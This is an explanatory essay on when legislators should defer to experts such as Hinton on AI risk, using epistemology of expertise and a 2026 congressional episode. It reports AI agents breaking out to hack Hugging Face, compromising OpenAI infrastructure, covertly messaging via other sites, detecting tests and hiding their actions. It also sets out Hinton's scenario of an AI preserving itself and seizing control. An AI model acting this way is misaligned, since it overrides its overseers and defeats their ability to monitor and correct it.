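# Deference to expert authority in AI safety: when one prominent thinker's view should move policymakers

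## What it means to defer to an expert

To defer to someone is to give weight to a claim because of who holds it, without having judged the arguments for it. People defer to mechanics, doctors and weather forecasters every day. Legislators defer to experts too, and the experts they consult broadly agree on most technical subjects, but not on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of the scientists who built the field think AI could kill everyone, while others who have won the same prizes think the idea is far-fetched. Most of the officials who must write the rules cannot tell from the technical arguments who is right. Philosophers call someone who cannot settle a question by their own knowledge of it a novice. A novice can still hold a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. The practical problem is how much one well-known person's opinion should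 change a novice's credence.

Seven such people recur in the debate over AI risk:

- Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. He told reporters after a closed Senate briefing in September 2026 that Congress may have one year left to impose safety measures, according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.
- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun, and also warns of catastrophe.
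- Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of extinction misplaced.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for some two decades that AI smarter than people would probably kill them.
- Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned, and now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.
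- Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and has called for the industry to slow down.

### Why reading the arguments is not enough

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the standard account of why novices have difficulty judging an expert's argument. It divides the statements in such an argument into esoteric ones, which belong to the field of expertise and which a novice cannot check from personal knowledge, and exoteric ones, which lie outside the field and which a novice can check, immediately or later. Most of the premises are esoteric. The step from premises to conclusion usually is too, so even a novice who takes every premise on trust may be unable to tell how strongly the premises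 support the conclusion.

Ma reports Hinton's argument that an AI system with a goal works out subgoals of its own, such as staying in operation, and that people may stand in the way of them. Hinton imagines an AI that someone has told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately clever system concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A really clever one understands that its instructors wanted a better world for people to live in, but it may still take control from them because that is the efficient way to get things done.

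A senator can follow this argument without being able to judge it. Goldman notes in a footnote that a statement can be esoteric either because a novice cannot understand it or because a novice understands it but cannot tell whether it is true. Hinton's premises are mostly of the second kind. Few people outside the field can weigh the evidence on whether trained systems form such subgoals, how often they do, and whether better training would prevent it. The plain language makes the case for AI risk more likely to mislead a novice than, say, a particle physics paper. A senator would quickly see that they could not assess the physics, but may believe they have assessed the carbon dioxide story after hearing it.

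Laypeople may later be able to check a statement that they cannot assess now. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In the year 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone there can look up and check. Specialists once conjectured that AI agents would work together to break into an outside company's computers, and since July 2026 any newspaper reader can confirm that they have. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a Senate subcommittee that he put the chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. By early 2029 a legislator should have a fair idea whether it happened, though a single 50% forecast is hard to judge right or wrong.

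The most important claims are harder to check. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to use that knowledge. Hinton's one-year warning has a milder version of this problem, because people will still dispute after the year ends whether the chance to regulate ended with it. A novice therefore has to judge a person's large, uncheckable claims partly by that person's record on smaller, checkable ones, and it's far from obvious how well success on the small ones carries over.

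### Being an expert and being reputed one

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than the great majority of people hold, and has the skill to use them on new questions. A reputed expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert. A person can be one without being the other. Grundmann, in *Experts*, points to scientific geniuses whom nobody recognised and to charlatans with a reputation for competence they lack.

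Under Goldman's definition, if two people disagree about most of the main questions in a field and one of them is largely wrong, that person is not an expert in the full sense. So a novice cannot list the experts before asking what they think, because making the list would require knowing the answers. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers people who know a field's evidence and the views others hold of it, whether or not they are right about the main questions. Hinton and LeCun both plainly qualify. On the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, a novice may be able to confirm only that someone is an expert in this weaker sense.

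There may also be questions on which nobody is an expert. Both philosophers require an expert to be competent by an absolute standard, as well as more competent than most people. Grundmann's example is the phrenologist Franz Gall. However much Gall studied skulls, he was never an expert on personality, because the shape of a skull does not reveal it. Nobody serious thinks AI research is like phrenology, but knowing how to build neural networks is different from knowing what machines cleverer than their builders would do. Hinton himself is modest about the second. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026), he calls the risk of losing control significant and says that experts are guessing at the odds.

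### When two experts disagree

Another philosopher, John Hardwig, makes the strongest case for deferring at all. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim, could not do it, cannot assess its merits, and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks it is still rational for this person to believe the claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. He also thinks the layperson ought not to make up their own mind. They may raise objections, but the experts must decide whether the objections are any good. He allows, however, that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

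Hardwig offers much less guidance when experts disagree. He says a layperson who cannot rank the experts must either suspend belief or choose on a basis they admit is not rational. This is little help to a legislator, since leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. In a later paper, published in 1991, Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind, and Goldman set out to argue against that description.

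Goldman's reply is that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may have other reasons, about the expert. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You have learned nothing about the vehicles so far, and a great deal about how far to believe what you heard. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do similar work for a novice who faces two rival experts:

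- The arguments each expert gives, including how each answers the other.
- Agreement from other experts, which adds weight only so far as they would not have agreed regardless of the truth.
- Appraisals by people able to judge expertise, among which Goldman counts degrees and other credentials.
- Interests and biases that could bend an expert's view, with or without dishonesty.
- The expert's track record on earlier questions whose answers the novice can now see, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of the five.

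The arguments come first on the list and are the hardest to use well. A novice watching a debate will rarely be justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of its premises, but can still observe how the experts respond to each other. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never rebuts anything in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the pattern is some sign that the first expert knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. Both the inference from performance to knowledge and the inference from knowledge to truth can fail.

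Performance in debate is an unreliable guide to expertise. Goldman concedes that quick, smooth answers may come from mastery of the subject or merely from practice at debating, and that a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further, arguing that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert who isn't also a skilled debater. A careful scientist hesitates, qualifies claims and says "we don't know", which can look like weakness to a committee with five minutes per witness. A legislator would do better to ignore fluency, note which objections went unanswered, and ask a specialist with no part in the debate whether those objections mattered.

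Levy argues that every test on the list requires the expertise it was supposed to replace. A novice can't judge whether other scientists' agreement is independent without knowing how scientists in that field properly rely on one another, or whether funding has corrupted a result without knowing how research funding normally works. In long-running disputes, both sides have impressive credentials and each accuses the other of bias. Levy concludes that people use such tests to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, and that the tests cannot help anyone who began by trusting the wrong sources.

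Much of this is right, and the AI debate supports the point about credentials. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same body of work, so policymakers can't use the award to choose between them. Levy's objection to track records is weaker for AI. Levy says that disputes tend not to last when novices can easily read the track records, so any dispute still running is one that track records have failed to settle. That fits climate change, where the argument is decades old and some parties work to obscure the evidence. But AI forecasts are newer, and many can only now be checked. Legislators also usually have some sources they can trust. One who already has decent sources on whether the Hugging Face break-in occurred can use them to judge who predicted something like it. As Levy says, someone who trusts bad sources will get bad results, and a checklist won't fix that.

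### How far one opinion should move a credence

If the evidence about an expert is usually weak, a novice needs a way to give it some weight without giving it too much. Goldman treats the expert's opinion as evidence and uses its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the expert is to hold that opinion if it is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, a cautious expert would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. A legislator starts with a credence of 5% that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. When the expert sounds the alarm, the legislator multiplies those odds by 2 to get 2 to 19, which is a credence of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

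The legislator's credence has nearly doubled but remains under 10%. The expert may privately think the danger more likely than not, but nothing in the calculation requires the legislator to adopt that figure. The size of the update depends on the ratio between the probability that the expert would sound the alarm if the danger is real and the probability that they would do so if it is not. An expert who would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 in either case has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's credence. An expert who would do so with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and only 0.08 if it is not has a ratio of 10, and would raise the same legislator's credence from 5% to about 34%.

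An expert's calm can also lower the estimated probability of danger. The first expert, after looking into the matter, would stay calm with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio is one third, so calm from this expert would lower a 5% estimate to about 1.7%. Reassurance is evidence of safety when it comes from someone who would have spoken up about a real danger, but not when that person would have given it in any case. Alarm from someone who is always alarmed is likewise not evidence of danger.

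These probabilities have to be estimated, and Goldman's kinds of evidence are, in effect, ways to do that. If a person gains money or attention from warnings, they are more likely to warn about a danger that isn't there, and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If they have kept quiet about past scares that came to nothing, the ratio grows. It also matters which event the legislator treats as the evidence. The informative event was that Hinton came to hold his view at all. Senators learned almost nothing when he voiced it at the briefing, because his alarm was public well before September 2026.

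### Agenda, credence and measure

An expert can influence a policymaker without changing any of the policymaker's credences. The least demanding way is to put a subject on the agenda. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton, Cotra and the AI-safety campaigner Max Tegmark to speak to senators for an hour, as The Next Web reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). To justify spending that hour, a legislator needs only to think that the speaker knows the field and might be right about something serious. A likelihood ratio barely above 1 is enough reason to listen when the stakes are large, and so is not knowing what the speaker will say.

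Before changing a credence, the legislator also needs some reason to think that this person would have said something different if the facts had been different. That reason has to hold up under questions about the person's competence and motives.

Choosing a policy takes further knowledge, because an estimate of the danger does not determine the remedy. Three proposals from September 2026 all start from alarm about AI but recommend different measures. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models, and says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes. Kokotajlo asked the Senate for more transparency, and for AI companies to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to something like 10%. Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, and create a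 Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To choose among these proposals, a legislator has to know what each would cost, whether companies or foreign rivals would evade it, and which risks the public is willing to bear. A computer scientist has no special authority on which risks the public will bear, and may have little on the other two questions.

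In September 2026, Congress was somewhere between the first stage and the third. Warnings had grown more urgent and were increasingly coming from inside the industry, but lawmakers had yet to agree on meaningful safeguards, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). This doesn't prove that lawmakers had discounted the warnings, since a senator could have believed everything Hinton said about the danger and still not known which bill to vote for.

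## How individuals have moved AI policy

The warnings that Congress heard in September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who was far less famous than Hinton. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent four months at the company and gave up his equity to leave, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He had reportedly worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text, according to Kanchwala in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. The headline of the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years, perhaps by counting his time at OpenAI. The agency put the audience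 for his posts at 100 million people.

Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the probability that AI will kill all or nearly all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). He also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years".

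The three statements differ more than the headlines suggested. Coxon made a claim about what his colleagues believe. A legislator can check that without knowing computer science, and Hubinger and Marks soon confirmed it, at least for themselves. Hubinger made a claim about AI itself and gave a probability, over a period more than twice as long as Coxon's. Marks gave no probability. None of them wrote that extinction was more likely than not.

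Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, but they differed on what to do. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pushed his existing bill, which would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human could operate. Nathaniel Moran, his Republican partner on that bill, wanted prudent policymaking that would let AI flourish. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

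Over the following weekend, the heads of the big AI companies also seemed to line up behind regulation. The private briefing that Sanders had arranged for senators of both parties took place on 16 September. The Next Web noted beforehand that no AI company was due to speak. After the briefing, Hinton told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill a week later. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems, pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed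 in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* likens to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, went well beyond anything Coxon or Hubinger had written. He called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

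Much of Kokotajlo's testimony on 30 September concerned misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He argued that people are losing the means to notice such systems, and gave three reasons. AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which researchers have been able to read for signs of trouble, is becoming less reliable. And they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He pointed out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He also quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam's prediction that models will come to seem aligned even when they are not.

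### What Congress did

The one bill with a realistic chance of passing stalled even as the warnings multiplied. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. By 16 September the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September the two senators negotiating the bill, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By early December Congress had passed no AI safety law.

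Lack of alarm doesn't fully explain the failure, because some of the people most worried about AI distrusted the Senate talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself, while OpenAI was the talks' warmest supporter. Coxon's post could not settle that dispute because it was about how dangerous AI might be, and the negotiators were stuck on who should write and enforce the rules.

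### Who was not moved

President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns about AI, and he kept resisting calls for more oversight, even from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk. Three days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess, and the AI-related bill Johnson planned for those days was a narrow one on data centres. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Many others were already calling AI a job for 2027, when they hoped to hold a majority.

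One dissenter, the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, spoke to Solender anonymously and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The Democrat added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

This is a reasonable way to think, up to a point. In an invented example, a lawmaker thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, and that a stranger who comes to the office is equally likely to be a sober judge or a habitual alarmist. A sober judge would make an extreme prediction with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. An alarmist would make one half the time in either case. After the stranger makes an extreme prediction, the lawmaker should lower the probability that the stranger is a sober judge from 50% to about 5%. But the lawmaker should still raise the probability that the danger is real from 1% to about 2.5%,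 because the stranger might be a sober judge.

A listener can think much less of a speaker and still come away somewhat more worried. The anonymous Democrat may have reacted this way, since they also said that Congress needs a better handle on AI, and supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me". Coxon had put the subject on this lawmaker's agenda without persuading them of anything he said about it. The drawback of judging speakers by how plausible their claims seem is that a lawmaker who starts out thinking the danger remote will think less of everyone who warns of it, including those who are careful.

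Some critics outside Congress rejected the warnings on other grounds. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, sees the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Both objections apply better to chief executives than to Coxon, who left the industry and gave up equity to give his warning. Neither directly addresses whether Hubinger's 10% figure is too high, though Lennard's is relevant to the agenda because a legislature with four working days left can't take up everything.

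### The precedent of 2023

Much the same thing had happened in 2023, with more eminent people. That May, Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science, left Google over his fears about AI. Late in the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by Hinton and many other AI researchers and executives. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

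Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed initiatives towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him as saying that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war", and that the world must take them seriously.

Guterres made a stronger claim than the one the signatories had signed. They had said the risk of extinction should be a priority, and he presented this as a finding about how large the threat was. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could have signed in good conscience, since it is sensible to prioritize a 1% chance of losing everyone.

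Fisher and Severini mainly object that Guterres presented the statement as the uniform assessment of experts, glossing over two deep divisions among them. The visible division is over whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, would be a mortal threat or a great good. The division they consider more basic is over whether AI will transform society at all. They call those who expect this "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and argue that the two camps differ mainly in their assumptions about history and technological change. If they are right, technical training is less useful for settling the argument than Guterres supposed.

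The criticism of Guterres is fair. A signed statement shows how many people agree with it, but not how many read it and declined to sign. But the second division has narrowed since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Kokotajlo told senators in September 2026 that AI systems write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has become hard to maintain that the technology will change little. The first division is as wide as ever, with Hinton and LeCun still on opposite sides.

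Coverage in 2026 repeated part of Guterres's mistake. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" suggests all of them, but in the first days the evidence for it came from a few employees of one company, which has disproportionately many people worried about extinction.

### What set Congress moving

Judged by timing alone, Coxon moved policymakers. The calls for action came within three days of his post, and many members were responding to it directly. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight. Yet Coxon was hardly a prominent thinker. Probably few people in Washington had heard of him on 7 September, so whatever authority he had came from where he had worked and from his decision to leave.

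Others had left AI companies in alarm, and Reuters mentions such resignations as background to the September warnings. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and Hinton's departure from Google was front-page news. Neither seems to have prompted dozens of members of Congress to speak out within three days. If similar words from better-known people had less effect, something besides the words must have changed.

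The behaviour of AI systems had changed. In July, OpenAI's agents had coordinated a breakout to reach Hugging Face. Agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. In the week of Coxon's post, six research groups reported that the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites that nobody had disclosed. Kokotajlo later told the Senate that the group behind the Hugging Face attack had about a thousand agents, and that there had been several such groups, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to investigate only one of the incidents and had six days on the premises.

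The politicians referred to these events when explaining their actions. When Sanders announced his briefing the day after Coxon's post, he said that AI had been getting enormous attention "in recent weeks" and that the speakers, including Cotra, would discuss the recent incident.

Advocates had also been arguing for greater caution for years, among them Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In June 2026 House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft AI law that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By mid-September members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis's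 *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). The Senate bill that Gold described on 10 September can hardly have been written in the two days since Coxon's post.

In July and August the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, using dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a three-step story that worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then turns to catastrophe. Focus groups are a weak guide to national opinion, but the result suggests why Coxon found such a large audience. He went straight to catastrophe, and people had already been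 hearing about the break-in on the news all summer.

Most likely, Coxon's post determined when Congress reacted and gave members something to react to, the incidents made the warning believable, and advocates had bills ready for members to endorse. Nobody can know what Congress would have done in September without the post or the break-in, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An approaching election and the sudden agreement among chief executives will have mattered too.

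How well Congress reasoned depends partly on why legislators became more worried. They were deferring if their only reason was that a former Anthropic employee was frightened, but not if they were responding to the fact that AI agents had broken into a company, which anyone could confirm.

### Counting the members who take the risk seriously

By November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) had provided a rough measure of members' positions by grading their public statements on catastrophic risk from AI. Among members of the next Congress, which sits from January 2027, 42 senators (42%) and 120 representatives (about 28%) earned an A or a B, the grades for those who have made statements taking the risk seriously.

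Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of grading. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the figure of 120 is less reliable than the 42. Claude also comes from the company whose employees had raised the alarm, which is a little awkward. Nothing in particular suggests that this skewed the grades, and a second person could easily test for it by grading the same statements without seeing Claude's grades.

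The count has a more serious limitation as evidence of what Coxon achieved, because it describes only one moment. Without grades produced by the same method in August, nobody can tell how many of the 42 senators came to their view in September and how many had held it for years.

A good grade does not commit a member to vote for any particular bill, and two members with an A may want incompatible laws. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, has a B, and Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging him for the post, has an A. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even 42 senators in full agreement could not pass one alone. Amram still thinks some congressional action in 2027 is achievable, more so if there is another media event on the scale of Coxon's. Amram also thinks Trump might change his position if enough of the public wanted him to, because Trump has never been very committed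 to particular policies.

### Stories and expertise in an experiment

September 2026 was a single case with many causes. An earlier experiment isolated one of them by testing whether legislators pay more attention to AI when they receive expert information or a story. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

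Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two, the controls, only described the organisation. One email in each pair was about technological competition and the other was about ethics. The stories included that of Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

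Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and their later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts* (2024), adds that this held regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI law.

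These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 5% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%, or 17 more offices in every thousand. Clicks are also a modest outcome, since they show only that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious. The emails came from an organisation, so the experiment can't show what happens when the messenger is a Nobel laureate or a researcher who has just resigned.

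Still, the result fits what happened in September. Coxon told a story and claimed inside knowledge in the same few sentences. If legislators respond to the two about equally, a surge of attention is poor evidence that they had weighed his expertise. Changing their positions may be harder than getting their attention. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports null effects from four field experiments in two state legislatures on whether lobbyists shift legislators' policy positions.

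In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Daniel Schiff found that experts largely set the early American agenda on AI and the public played little part. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examine how new issues come to divide the parties, and observe that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. A select committee like the one Gallego proposed could give both parties the same experts to consult on a claim like Coxon's, provided its members hire staff who don't already belong to one side.

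## Whether the person's expertise covers the question

A committee that wants advice on a warning about AI has to decide which experts to ask about which part of it. Most warnings, and most reassurances, combine claims about five things:

- What present AI systems do. The people who build and test them know most about this, including outside evaluators such as METR.
- How fast the systems will improve. Forecasters and people who measure trends have useful skills, and staff at AI companies see the newest evidence first, but nobody has a long record of getting this right.
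- Whether developers can keep the systems to the goals they intend. Alignment researchers work on this, and it helps to know how neural networks learn. Nobody has yet been able to study a system that is better than people at everything.
- How society would respond. Economists, political scientists and security officials all know something about this, and legislators know how legislatures behave.
- Which law would help. Lawyers and regulators know what a rule can achieve, and engineers know whether the test or device it requires would work.

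A legislator can weigh a speaker's claims separately, because the same person may deserve a likelihood ratio of 5 on one claim and barely more than 1 on another.

### What "maybe a year" contains

Hinton's warning that Congress has perhaps a year before people lose control of AI involves all five. According to Anadolu Agency's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he reasoned that AI has begun to design better AI, and that forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive have shrunk from 30–50 years to 10 or 20, and now to a few years or even one.

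The claim that AI helps to design AI is about present systems. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he presumably depends on other people for news from inside the companies, but he also has some evidence of his own. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he recently gave GPT a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm, and within minutes it designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results. The same work would once have taken about a week. But Hinton chose the problem and judged what the results meant, so his experience is better evidence that AI speeds up research than that AI can do research alone. Kokotajlo told senators that the companies were only starting to train AI to do the whole research process.

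On the pace of progress, Hinton was largely passing on other people's opinions. He credited the shortest forecasts to "many researchers", and a senator who wants to rely on those forecasts should ask the researchers. Wood reports that earlier that week Hinton had told Australian radio that most experts expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. Both statements can be true, but they leave very different impressions. His own figures have also changed. In June he expected AI to pass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, according to Fortune (2026), and by 6 October "maybe a year" had become one or two years.

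He does know things that bear on the pace. In June he argued that language models can get much smarter without much more data, which is a question about how neural networks learn. In December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he relied on a trend in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. A novice can calculate that going from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, requires a little over seven doublings, which would take just over four years at that rate. It's much harder to know whether the trend will hold, or speed up as AI does more of the research.

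The claim about control is the closest to Hinton's field. He says that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal someone gives them, and that nobody knows whether people can control smarter ones. He puts the risk somewhere between well above 1% and well below 99%. Even this uncertainty is useful to a legislator, because if someone with Hinton's knowledge has found no reliable method of control, anyone who says the problem is solved should have to produce the method.

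With a one-year deadline, the best choice for Congress depends on how long a law takes to pass and start working. A new agency that needed two years to hire staff and write rules would come too late, and a weaker measure that companies could follow next month might be worth more. Senators know more about this than Hinton does, and he seems aware of his limits here. After the briefing he was slightly more hopeful about politics, but he pointed out that the senators who attended were already the more concerned ones.

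As for the law itself, Hinton told an MIT audience in 2023 that he had no "nice simple solution", according to AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. He now favours something like the approval of new medicines, in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. Ma reports that lawmakers responded well to this comparison. Drug regulators could tell them how much evidence to demand and what delays to expect, but not whether the comparison holds, because AI systems, unlike drugs, can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

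Hinton has also said that a "kill switch" won't hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Whether a very capable system could get round a switch is partly a question for computer scientists, but whether Congress should require one for the years in which it would still work depends on the costs and alternatives. His proposal that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research, which TechSpot reports, also combines a technical question with a policy one. He is well placed to say that the present share is too small, but the figure of a third doesn't follow from the theory of neural networks.

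### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts who pass judgement on another field's questions epistemic trespassers. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while makers of vitamin C tablets funded his campaign and made large profits.

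For Ballantyne, a field is a set of questions. An expert in it has enough of the relevant evidence to answer them responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. People who realise that they lack another field's evidence or skills, and that the question calls for them, have a reason to be less confident in their answer. They can escape this conclusion only with a good defence, and Ballantyne considers three:

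- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the answer, as one might reasonably think of astrology.
- The expert's own field already settles the question conclusively.
- The expert's skills transfer to the other field.

He thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of them. Hinton can't claim that his own evidence is conclusive, because he has said that everyone is guessing. The defence from transferable skills is more tempting. In a 1941 experiment at a school in Cincinnati, researchers explained to some boys how water bends light, then had them shoot BB guns at an underwater target. When the researchers changed the depth of the target, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had heard no explanation. Their knowledge transferred, but the new task was almost identical to the one they had just done. Training neural networks and predicting how governments will handle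 them are much less alike. Even an expert whose skills did transfer would still need the other field's evidence.

Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or give up confident answers. He doesn't object to experts looking into questions outside their field. They can also make conditional claims about what follows if another field supports a premise. Hinton could tell senators that if companies build systems smarter than people in the next few years, he knows of no way to control them reliably. Forecasters could then estimate how likely companies are to do so. Much of what Hinton told Australian radio came close to a conditional claim of this kind. He said that nobody knows how to control such systems, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody does.

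The main difficulty with applying this to AI is that many important questions belong to no single field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. His example is the cause of the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the more practical example of how to move America's electricity grids to renewable power. No engineer or climatologist can answer that alone, but a group of them could.

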